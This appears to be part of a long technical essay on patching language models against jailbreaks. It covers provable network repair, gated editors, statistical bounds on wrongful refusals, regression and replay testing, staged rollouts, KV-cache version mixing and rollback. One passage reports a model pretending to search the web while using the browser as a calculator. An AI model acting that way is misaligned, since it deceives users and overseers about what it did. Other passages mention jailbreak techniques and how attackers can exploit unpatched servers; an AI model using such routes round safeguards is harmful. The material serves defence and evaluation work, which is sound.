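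"Smallest" refers to the change in the weights, which does not reliably predict the change in behaviour, as Patcher's experiments also showed. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, on 752 photographs, most of which it had mislabelled. Of the ten layers they tried, seven had a repair, two provably had none, and the search on one ran out of time. The repair that lost the least accuracy on ordinary photographs took 8 minutes 28 seconds and lowered it by 5.3 percentage points. Ordinary retraining on the 752 photographs took more than an hour and lowered it by at least 13 points.

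For a finite list like this, the guarantee about the result adds little to a test, because anyone can run the repaired network on all 752 photographs and check the labels. A proof is more valuable when it covers infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur produced such a proof for a network of 13,350 weights used to decide which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. The network is linear within any region where the same units are active, so a linear requirement that holds at the region's corners holds everywhere inside it. They repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space in 21.2 seconds, and all 5,466 correct answers sampled elsewhere stayed correct. They used two-dimensional slices because existing methods could not compute this network's regions in all five of its input dimensions. A language model has far more dimensions to cover, since it represents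 each token with thousands of numbers.

### A patch that acts only near the fault

Fu and Li (2021) object in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that changing weights can affect inputs far from the fault. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network beside it. One part of the patch computes a correction, and the other acts as a switch that is fully on inside the faulty region and drops steeply to zero outside it.

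In the two-unit example, the units switch at 0 and 1, so the inputs from 1 to 2 form one region. A suitable correction there subtracts *x* − 1, which lowers *f*(2) by 1 and leaves *f*(1) unchanged. If the switch is steep enough, the output for every input below 1 stays exactly the same. The patched function therefore meets both requirements, which no change to *a* and *b* could do.

A correction is usually nonzero at the edge of its region, so it also affects a thin strip just outside that region. Fu and Li prove that the strip can be made thin enough that no neighbouring region goes from meeting the requirement to violating it. The network's output stays exactly the same in regions that don't touch the repaired one.

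REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions in a simplified aircraft network with about 3,000 weights. The repair took 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method took about 26 seconds on the same task and left accuracy at 85.6%.

Fu and Li patched a version of the image classifier AlexNet with 60 million weights, attaching the patch to a late layer to keep the calculation manageable. The guarantee therefore covers images whose activations at that layer lie away from the repaired region, and nobody can identify those images by looking at them. After 50 repairs, accuracy had fallen from 83.1% to 81.3%.

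A language model would pose two further problems. Networks with more units tend to have more and smaller regions, so the region around a reported jailbreak might not contain even a close paraphrase. And transformers, the type of network behind current language models, multiply activations by one another when they combine information from different tokens, so their output is not linear within regions and REASSURE's construction does not apply.

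### From image classifiers to language models

Both methods change the network's architecture, either by duplicating the network or by adding parts to it. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) changes only the existing parameters. It adds conditions that keep each unit in a chosen state for the inputs under repair, which makes the problem linear without duplicating the network. These conditions may rule out some valid repairs, but the method scales to large image classifiers such as ResNet152.

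In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur applied provable repair to transformers that label images. They changed only the last-layer weights for labels that occur in the repair list. This let them repair 2,000 images in about 24 minutes and lose only 0.12 points of accuracy elsewhere, whereas the usual linear program ran out of memory beyond 700 images. In a later comparison in *RepTran* (2026), one version of their method still timed out on five of nine benchmarks from one set of images.

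The closest work to a language-model patch is *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which repaired BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, and its smaller relative DistilBERT. Both models were acting as classifiers. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). The faults were the models' errors on sentences that someone had altered to fool them.

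WARP changes the layer just before the final one. It approximates the effect of a small weight change as linear, solves for the best change, and repeats the calculation from the new weights until it has corrected every listed fault. It also constrains the changes to protect a second list of sentences, which the model already classifies correctly. For every model and task tested, WARP corrected all the faults and kept all the protected sentences right. The next table shows the results for sentences on neither list.

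| Task and model | Faults repaired | Sentences protected | Accuracy on new attacks | Accuracy on other ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 108 | 800 | 22.3% → 69.0% | 98.2% → 91.4% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 105 | 800 | 23.2% → 64.7% | 98.5% → 92.7% |
| Entailment, DistilBERT | 47 | 200 | 37.4% → 44.1% | 99.2% → 83.8% |
| Entailment, BERT | 50 | 200 | 39.3% → 47.9% | 99.0% → 86.2% |

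DistilBERT kept its results on all 200 protected sentence pairs but lost 15 points of accuracy on the others. Without a protected list, accuracy on ordinary text fell almost to zero. The list clearly helps, but it does not reliably protect sentences outside it.

Hsu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for unlisted inputs by calculating, for each repaired sentence, how far the numbers entering the changed layer can move without changing the label. The bound is conservative, since labels first changed at 25 to 400 times that distance. But a developer cannot easily tell which rewordings stay within it. Hsu and colleagues leave text generation to future work.

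### Proofs that cover any later update

A developer who expects to patch a model many times might prefer one proof that covers all the patches. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range for each weight such that any combination of values within the ranges keeps accuracy on an earlier task above a chosen minimum. Developers can then train the model however they like, as long as they move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest value inside it.

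In the two-unit example, suppose the earlier task requires *f*(1) to be at least 0.8, so any *a* from 0.8 upwards is safe. The safety rule required *a* = 0.5, which is outside that range. The developer therefore has to raise *a* to 0.8, which makes *f*(2) 1.6 instead of 1. This preserves the old behaviour but does not fix the fault. The guarantee does not cover the new task because it has to hold for any update.

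Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image networks and on small classifiers that take their input from a language model and detect hate speech or the sentiment of reviews. The guaranteed minimum applies to average performance, so individual answers can still change. The calculated bounds also get looser as networks become deeper and wider, which can leave almost no room to change the early layers. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by keeping updates within a range that is provably safe for the original task.

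*In-Cell Learning* (2026) proves that a language model that generates text can keep learning without any change to its released file, which stores each weight in four bits. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and approvals all refer to that file, so an operator has good reason to want it unchanged. But the proof doesn't cover the model's behavior, which will change when the model learns something.

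The proofs about behaviour in this recent work therefore cover only classifiers and control policies. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes the black-box nature of language models as a fundamental challenge for certifying them.

### A gate that leaves other inputs alone

There is a much simpler way to guarantee that a patch leaves most inputs alone, and it works for a model of any size. The developer puts a gate in front of the patch, as in conditional steering. If *g*(*x*) is the gate's score for an input and *θ* its threshold, then

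*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) whenever *g*(*x*) < *θ*.

The patch can change behavior only in the trigger region, the set of inputs that score *θ* or more. Proving this requires reading the code to confirm that an input below the threshold goes to the same model with the same weights and instructions, but it doesn't require understanding the weights. A safety classifier that blocks flagged requests and passes the rest through is a gate of this kind.

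Researchers have built model editors on the same principle. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) describes one, called GRACE, that attaches a list of entries to a chosen layer, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activations produced by an input whose output the developer wants to correct. When a new input arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the new activations lie within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise, the original computation continues.

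SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), works outside the model. It stores each correction as text, and a scope classifier predicts whether a new question falls under one of them. If so, a small second model answers using the correction. Otherwise the question goes to the original model. A survey, *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023), criticises SERAC for relying too heavily on example edits to train the classifier and the second model.

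This guarantee is stronger than weight edits offer. A ROME edit slightly changes the value for almost every key, and AlphaEdit protects a chosen list only approximately. With a gate, a question about algebra that scores below the threshold is processed exactly as before. The guarantee also holds after a second patch, because an input that opens neither gate still goes to the original model. Removing a gate restores the earlier system completely.

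It also limits what Anthropic's June classifier can have done to Fable 5, provided that Anthropic changed nothing else. If both the old and new filters pass an exchange, the user gets what the old system would have given. Side effects occur only in exchanges that one filter flags and the other passes, such as the programmer's debugging request that went to the weaker model. Answers to algebra questions got no worse unless the new filter flagged the exchange.

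However, the guarantee holds for any trigger region, including a useless one. A gate that fires on every input satisfies it, since no inputs are left outside the region to protect. The effect on users depends on which inputs fall inside the region, and nobody can list those inputs for a learned gate.

Suppose a GRACE entry holds the activations of the reported nerve-agent prompt. A paraphrase of that prompt is at a distance of 0.8 from the entry, and the pharmacist's question about atropine is at 0.6. Any radius large enough to include the paraphrase will also include the pharmacist's question. Choosing another layer might separate the two, but the developer would have to test whether it does.

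The starting radius can be very large. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) used GRACE with cosine distance and an initial radius of 1.0. By the usual definition of cosine distance, vectors at right angles are 1 apart, so a new entry would initially cover half of all possible directions. GRACE can adjust its radii as more edits arrive.

### Proving what, exactly?

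Every proof of a repair needs a precise requirement. Fu and Li write theirs as a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, both described by linear inequalities. Under one of their rules for the aircraft network, the advice must be "strong right" if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. "Near" and "from the left" are defined as ranges for three numbers, and the advice is "strong right" when that option gets the highest score, so two engineers who check the same situation against the rule will agree.

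For a jailbreak, the corresponding rule would be that if a request is harmful, the answer must not help. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful request to replace those ranges. The request may be written as a riddle or a program. Whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows. A defender may also send the same words as an attacker.

A developer could define a harmful answer as one that a classifier labels harmful. WildGuard, the judge in PatchBench, gives every answer a definite label, so a proof that the patched model never produces an answer WildGuard labels harmful would at least be meaningful. But WildGuard's labels are sometimes wrong. The proof would not rule out harmful answers that WildGuard mislabels as harmless, and an attacker would need to find only one.

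One reply is that a proof about side effects needs no definition of harm. To show that a patch has changed nothing else, the developer compares the new model with the old one, which serves as the specification. Unlike Hayden and colleagues' proofs about server updates, this comparison needs no written list of what users rely on. Tools for comparing two neural networks directly exist, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) cites two earlier ones, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff.

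Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, develop the same idea for language models, with a statistical bound in place of a proof. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can change it afterwards. The developer then runs the original and updated models on real traffic and counts how often their decisions differ on inputs outside the declared set, which doesn't require anyone to judge which decision was right.

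They measured updates to models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, mainly on multiple-choice questions. When an update was meant for one subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions it changed were inside the declared region. The changes outside the region barely registered in ordinary accuracy scores. For the medical and legal updates to their two main models, accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points, even though 7% to 13% of the decisions switched between right and wrong. Training the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts, much as Patcher's anchors do, reduced these changes enough to certify that at most 5% of decisions outside the region had changed.

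The method fails on open-ended chat. Usama and Qadir ran an unchanged model twice with the questions grouped into different batches, which slightly alters the rounding in its arithmetic. This alone changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses. With that much variation already present, no update could be certified. The variation also limits the guarantee that a gate provides, since an unflagged question gets the same computation as before but not necessarily the same answer.

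Even where the comparison works, someone has to specify where the model should stay the same. If the developer declares "questions about nerve agents" as the region where the patch may change answers, the pharmacist's question may fall inside it, and the certificate would then permit any change to his answer. The developer could declare "requests for help making nerve agents" instead. Usama and Qadir allow a region described in words, with a fixed judge to decide what belongs in it, and that judge would have to distinguish the pharmacist's question from a poisoner's request.

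## How many tests it takes to bound a side effect

Usama and Qadir's certificate depends on sampling, and so does almost any claim a developer can make about how a patch affects ordinary users. Suppose the chatbot's developer has retrained its filter to block the scattered-program trick. The service handles 100 million requests a day, nearly all harmless. Before shipping the patch, the developer draws 500 harmless requests at random from last month's traffic and runs them through the patched system, which answers all of them.

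### What 500 clean tests rule out

Let *p* be the true share of harmless requests that the patched system refuses. A random request passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent requests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer wants the largest *p* that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

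*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper limit after *n* tests without a failure. For 500 tests it is 0.6%.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on wrongful refusals | Refusals a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 600,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

If a patch makes a model refuse one harmless request in 50, the model would still answer all 500 harmless prompts in a test about once in 24,000 tries, so a test of that size is enough to catch it. But if the patch makes the model refuse only one in 1,000, the model would answer all 500 prompts 61% of the time, and the test would miss the problem.

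If one of the 500 requests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.95%. The developer can't draw another 500 and report only the clean run. A patch that refuses one request in 500 passes such a test 37% of the time, so a few redraws would probably produce a clean run.

The limit also applies only to the average over all traffic. If one request in ten million is a pharmacist's question about antidotes to nerve agents, a patch that refused every such question would still have a 74% chance of passing three million random tests. To show that the patch refuses fewer than one in 1,000 of these questions, the developer needs to test about 3,000 of them and see no refusals. At ten a day, collecting them would take most of a year. The developer could have a model write the questions instead, as PatchBench did, but the limit would then apply to the model's questions, which may differ from those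 pharmacists ask.

### Running both versions on the same prompts

A wrongful refusal is a side effect of the patch only if the old version would have answered. To check, the developer can give each test prompt to both versions and count the answers that went from right to wrong (*b*) and from wrong to right (*c*). Over *N* prompts, the average score changes by (*c* − *b*)/*N*. If *b* and *c* are both 300, the average stays the same, even though the new version gets 300 prompts wrong that the old version got right.

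Researchers call a change from right to wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as *b*/*N*. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in text classifiers even after very small changes to training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when an update brought a smaller overall gain, so a nearly unchanged average score is weak evidence that few individual answers have changed.

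Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six updates to open models. All six raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. But when asked about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 answered the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, while its replacement, Qwen 3, answered the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, five updates each broke 10 to 17 solutions, at least 8% of those the old model had got right.

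Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers would flip, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved. No signal worked best for every task and update, and combining them rarely helped. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which clearly raised accuracy in only one of three examples, by 1.8 points. Sending requests back also loses answers that the update had improved, which limits the gain.

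These were whole new models, so a retrained filter should cause far fewer flips. But the developer still can't reliably identify the damaged answers without running the requests.

### Flips that mean nothing

Some answers change even when nobody has altered the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same 8-billion-weight Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions. Tiny numerical errors changed 1.3% of the scores. Running the model on different hardware or with different software changed 2.4% to 2.8% of them.

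To separate damage from noise, Kübler and colleagues adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version is no worse, each of these changes is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For example, if 60 of 10,000 answers go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, the average falls by only 0.2 points. But a fair coin lands heads at least 60 times in 100 only about 3% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of harm. A developer who treated the two averages as if they came from separate sets of questions could have a margin of error of 1.4 points and would not detect the drop.

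With this method, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-weight model. However, the test detects only a net decline, so it would miss 300 answers flipping from right to wrong if another 300 flipped from wrong to right. A developer worried about side effects would want to read the 300 lost answers. Comparing the old version with itself first gives a background rate of flips as a baseline.

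Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving money by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times with some randomness on a test of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Removing these questions missed 11% of the flips produced by one compressed version of the model and 14% of those produced by another. The loss could be larger for a jailbreak patch, because a filter can block a question that the model has always answered correctly.

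Chatbots normally pick their words with some randomness, so they may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each of 2,000 questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Accuracy reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions and reliably fell on 12.7%, although the 12.7% was within the range that Cacioli got by shuffling the version labels. For a pair of Llama models, scoring one answer per question missed 42% of the changes that ten answers revealed, and a quarter of the changes it detected were noise.

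Repeating a prompt shows how the response to it has changed, but it doesn't replace testing new prompts. Asking 500 questions ten times each does not lower the limit to 3/5,000, because the ten answers to one question tend to succeed or fail together.

### Judges, and hundreds of behaviours at once

Nobody can read three million answers, so another model has to grade them. If the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will raise 3,000 false alarms. If the patch refuses one harmless request in a million, about three real refusals will be mixed in with them, but staff could still read that many answers. Refusals that the grader misses are harder to deal with. Missing one in five at random raises the limit from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*, which is tolerable. But if the grader never detects a certain kind of refusal, such as a polite answer about atropine that leaves out the dose, running more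 tests won't reveal it.

The developer will also want to check behaviours other than refusals. If it tests 200 behaviours, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about ten false alarms from a patch that changed nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of behaviours tested, which leaves 0.025% for each. If *n* tests of a behaviour show no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is then ln(4,000)/*n*, or about 8.3/*n*. To reach the same limit, each of the 200 behaviours therefore needs less than three times as many clean tests as a behaviour checked alone.

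Kübler and colleagues compare ways to combine results from several benchmarks. Pooling all the flips works best when the damage is widespread, and taking the largest drop on any single benchmark works best when only one benchmark is affected. The second method seems better suited to a jailbreak patch, whose damage is likely to be narrow, but it can detect the damage only if one of the benchmarks covers the affected subject.

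### Test suites for model services

When a company builds on someone else's model, the provider may change that model without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that such companies write down how the model must behave, test each area of risk separately, and block any update that fails. In its exploratory trials, targeted tests revealed regressions that did not show up in overall scores. *ReCatcher* (2025), which presents a testing tool for models that write Python code, found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing declarations and imports.

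*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompt templates or the main documents change. Because wording varies from run to run, the tests check for broken rules, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, and don't require identical text.

These suites are good at catching the return of a known fault. But somebody chose the cases, so passing 3,000 of them does not give the 1-in-1,000 limit that 3,000 random requests would. If a developer keeps adjusting a patch until the suite passes, the result is even less informative about other requests.

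A suite can also miss a common fault by measuring the wrong thing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs made Anthropic's models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also made users' reports harder to investigate.

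### Replaying real conversations

In shadow testing, the new version processes real requests but users see only the old version's answers. OpenAI does something similar with stored conversations. It removes the old model's reply, has the new model write another, and grades the result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often new models would misbehave in 20 ways, then compared the estimates with the actual rates after release.

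According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4, off by a factor of 21, was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted this behavior in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and then found it in 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can probably reduce.

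Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was about as accurate overall as replay. But replay was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half. The reason to test a patch is to find such changes, so replay looks useful here even though most behaviours should stay the same.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. On the imagined service, a fault at that rate would occur 500 times a day. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It would not include a pharmacist whose hospital connects to the model through its own software. Because the method regenerates only one reply, it can't show whether someone who is refused rephrases the question or gives up.

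### Releasing to a few users first

A staged rollout shows how people react. The developer might send a random 1% of requests to the patched version and compare them with the rest. Staff will want to check the results every few minutes and stop as soon as something looks wrong, but an ordinary statistical test's stated false-alarm rate holds only if they check once. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons of two identical versions and tested after every new pair of observations. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs.

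Lindon and colleagues at Netflix use a sequential test instead. Its margin of error is wide enough to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% across all looks combined. By their formulas, the margin after 1,000 observations is about twice that of a single-look test, so the same precision takes roughly four times as much data. But staff can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The method caught one faulty Netflix release in 65 seconds and another in 11, whereas existing tests there would have taken at least 30 minutes. A second rule ends the trial when any remaining difference must be too small to matter.

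They also compare the whole range of waiting times before a film starts, because the average can stay the same even when people with slow connections wait much longer.

Netflix could count failed playbacks as they happened, but a wrongful refusal looks like a successful block in the logs, so someone has to grade it before it can be counted. Rare requests also take longer to appear in a trial. If the whole service receives ten antidote questions a day, a 1% trial would receive one every ten days on average. Lindon and colleagues likewise found that problems on rarely used devices take longer to detect.

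Other faults take time to appear. Anthropic found that one bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and had passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use. A longer trial may catch faults like this, but it can still miss harm that nobody measures. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o missed such harm when users liked the flattering version. A slow rollout has another drawback for a jailbreak patch, since the reported jailbreak keeps working on the other 99% of requests.

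### Random prompts and chosen prompts

Sampling can help estimate the risk from attacks as well as side effects, provided that the attacks resemble the sample. A prompt that fails once may succeed if someone repeats it often enough, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's chance of producing dangerous instructions. They then take the ten highest scores and extend the trend to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

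This is more informative than a count of zero failures because it uses the near misses. But Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies.

Three million clean tests support the claim that a request *x* drawn from last month's traffic *D* has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but they don't limit how likely the worst single *x* is to fail. If a working jailbreak has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being drawn from *D*, the developer's tests will almost certainly miss it. Real attackers adapt, though, and one who finds it by trial and error can send it as often as they like. If they post it online, other people will send it too, and last month's traffic will no longer be a fair sample of what the service receives.

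## Which guarantees of live patching carry over to models

Once a jailbreak spreads, it keeps working while the developer tests a fix. Kernel administrators can apply a patch quickly because livepatch already defines when each task may switch to the new code, how to reverse a patch, and how successive patches combine. How many of these guarantees a model's developer gets depends mainly on which part of the system the patch changes.

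| Patch | Isolation: what provably stays the same | Consistent switching: what goes stale | Rollback | Stacking | Can a reviewer read it? | Testing for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel function | often a large, describable set of calls | sometimes data in memory | return to the old function | one cumulative patch | yes | review and tests |
| Classifier | exchanges that both the old and new filters pass | nothing in the main model | reinstate the old filter | separate filters add up predictably | its written rules, not its weights | compare two verdicts |
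| Learned prefix | nothing | stored results for all later text | stop attaching it | later prefixes undid an earlier one | no | compare whole answers |
| Steering | with a gate, requests that leave it shut | stored results in later layers | stop adding the numbers | hardly tested | the formula, not its effect on answers | count gate openings, compare answers |
| Weight edit | a chosen list of inputs, approximately | stored results in later layers | restore the saved weights | one batch beats a series | the formula, not its effect on answers | compare whole answers |
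| Retraining | nothing | stored results in most or all layers | reload the old model | nobody can take out one repair | the training examples, not the weights | compare whole answers |

Replacing the classifier comes closest to replacing a kernel function, although it leaves the fault in the model. It is also the easiest change to test, because a developer can run the old and new classifiers over three million stored exchanges and read only those they classify differently. A patch inside the model can alter the wording of any answer, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

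### Old results under new weights

Suppose the developer replaces the chatbot's weights in the middle of a user's conversation. The model uses all the earlier text each time it picks a token. To avoid processing that text again, the server keeps two lists of numbers for each token at each layer in the KV cache. The old weights produced those lists, so if the new version uses them, the server is mixing versions, much like a kernel task that runs the old `begin_move` and then the new `finish_move`.

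Operators have a reason to allow this. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, found that reusing the old cache let an updated DeepSeek model start its answers two to five times sooner on three sets of questions about long documents. They also asked four updated models to find one value in long lists of records. At 32,000 tokens, one DeepSeek update lost 0.5% of its correct answers by using its predecessor's cache, GLM-5.3 lost 4%, another DeepSeek update lost 27% and a Qwen model lost 78%.

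Their result with an early DeepSeek model is more relevant to jailbreaks. Without the later training in following instructions, the model usually repeated the question and scored zero. When it used a cache from the later version, it gave the right value 91% of the time at 2,000 tokens, although its weights had not changed. The cache had carried over the later model's handling of the instructions. A cache from an unpatched model might likewise carry over some of that model's tendency to answer a jailbreak.

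Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, trained two versions of a model to label film reviews in opposite ways, then let one use the other's cache. Accuracy fell from 89% to 75% for a model with half a billion weights and from 95% to 90% for one with 7 billion. At 32 billion the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. A base model and its instruction-trained sibling, whose labels agreed, lost no accuracy. A jailbreak patch is meant to change how a model responds to certain prompts, so it resembles the case with opposite labels more than the one where labels agreed. However, these tests did not involve refusals, and the effect on a large model's refusals could be small.

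### How serving software changes versions

The programs that run models can already replace weights without a restart. Engineers built this feature mainly for reinforcement learning, in which the weights change after every training step. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* describes three ways to pause the server, which can abort the requests in progress, wait for them to finish, or freeze them and resume under the new weights. A resumed answer begins with tokens from the old version and ends with tokens from the new one. vLLM can label which version produced each token, and it can empty the cache during the pause so that the new weights reprocess all the earlier text.

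SGLang, another such program, by default empties the cache after an update. It can also report which parts of a prompt relied on results from older weights. Emptying the cache requires an idle server, and according to PyTorch, only SGLang's abort mode guarantees that the server will be idle.

Training runs can tolerate some mixing of an old cache with new weights. *Motif 3* (2026) reports keeping the old cache through each weight update and adjusting how much the resulting examples counted in training. This adjustment does not correct a mixed answer that a user receives.

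Consistent switching therefore carries over for individual requests. If the server finishes or aborts every request, loads the new weights and empties the cache, only the new version computes later tokens. An engineer can confirm this by reading the serving code, without understanding the weights. A separate check can confirm that the weights arrived. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that fills a server's memory with random numbers before the first transfer, so any weights the transfer misses will differ from the originals when the system compares them.

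The guarantee is easier to lose when many servers share one cache. Song and colleagues examined three connectors that link vLLM to shared storage, and found that all three looked up entries by the text and a few facts about the model, such as its name, but not by the version of its weights. During a gradual update, a new server can therefore fetch results that an old one stored. In a simulated update, a new server that started with an empty local cache received old results on all 100 requests, and its accuracy was 73%. Adding the version to the lookup raised accuracy to 92%. This required separate storage for each version but added no measurable delay.

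The same problem affects adapters, small sets of extra weights that a server adds to an unchanged model. Adapters would be convenient for delivering a retrained patch, since vLLM can load and unload them while running and can replace one under the same name. But when Song and colleagues replaced an adapter on SGLang without changing its name or location, the server used the old adapter's results for the entire 5,376-token opening of the prompt.

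### What the conversation still contains

Emptying the cache does not remove the old version's answers, because they are part of the text the new version must process. If the unpatched chatbot has given half of a nerve-agent recipe, the patched version receives a conversation in which the assistant has been cooperating.

Old text in a conversation can keep influencing a model for a long time. *Lost with a Map* (2026) gave eight models a piece of information and later replaced it. At first all eight relied more on the new information, but four turns later half relied more on the old and half showed no clear preference. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) took conversations that had gone badly, altered one of the model's replies at a time, and replayed the user's messages. In 63.7% of the selected conversations, at least one such change improved the outcome, although most changes made no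 difference.

Neither study concerned jailbreaks, but both suggest testing a patch on conversations the old version has begun to answer. When patching a kernel, a programmer can write code to convert old records. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is to rerun the filter over the whole conversation and delete or close what it flags.

An agent, a model that carries out a long job by itself, also leaves changes outside the conversation. Suppose an agent has taken a company's login page offline to repair a security hole. It edits the code and asks to test the repair, but a classifier deployed during the job blocks the test as hacking, so the page stays offline. Livepatch avoids some half-finished operations by waiting until a task has left the affected functions. The pause controls in vLLM and SGLang apply to requests, and an agent's job consists of many requests, so a patch can still take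 effect between two of them, before the job is finished.

### At once, at the next request or at the next conversation

| When the patch takes effect | What an attacker can still get | What other users lose |
|---|---|---|
| At once | nothing more from the old version | answers in progress stop or start again |
| At the next request | the rest of the current answer | the next reply starts late, and behaviour may change mid-task |
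| At the next conversation | answers for as long as the conversation stays open | very little, but the operator must run both versions |

Waiting until the next conversation to apply a patch is fine for a change of tone or a minor fix. It is unsuitable for a dangerous fault, because an attacker who hears about the patch can keep an old conversation going. A kernel task that never leaves an affected function causes a similar delay, but usually nobody has arranged it on purpose. A time limit on old conversations would help, but it would interrupt some agents.

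Switching at the next request limits the attacker to one more answer from the old version. For most jailbreaks, that risk seems acceptable because it lets everyone else's answers finish. But if one answer could help someone make a nerve agent, the developer should stop answers in progress. A new filter can check every open conversation and stop only those it flags, while the rest switch at their next request. Replacing a classifier also leaves the main model's cache valid, so nobody has to wait for the server to process an hour of text again.

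In a large service, patching "at once" also requires updating every machine. Under vLLM's guidance, operators who run separate servers behind a load balancer pause and update each one individually. Until the last server is updated, an attacker can keep resending a prompt in the hope of reaching an unpatched one. The developer could prevent this by taking unpatched servers out of service first, which temporarily reduces capacity.

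The most disruptive way to switch at once is to turn the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the shutdown, cites the defensive work such models do. In a single release, Firefox's developers had fixed 271 bugs found by an earlier Mythos model. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, of which 97 had patches. A shutdown does interrupt this work, but the low number of patches suggests that defenders were already short of people to make repairs, a shortage that a few weeks without the model would not have changed much.

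### Going back, and what stays behind

The ability to undo a patch carries over well to models, because restoring a saved copy of the weights brings back exactly the same model. Undoing a kernel patch can be harder, since the patch may have altered data that somebody must repair by hand. Restoring weights can also be fast. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that loading a model with a trillion weights from disk takes several minutes, while copying it directly between machines takes about seven seconds. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports cutting a full restart of a similar model from 8.8 minutes to about half a minute. OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o therefore took a day more because of the size of the service and the company's caution than because of any limit on copying weights.

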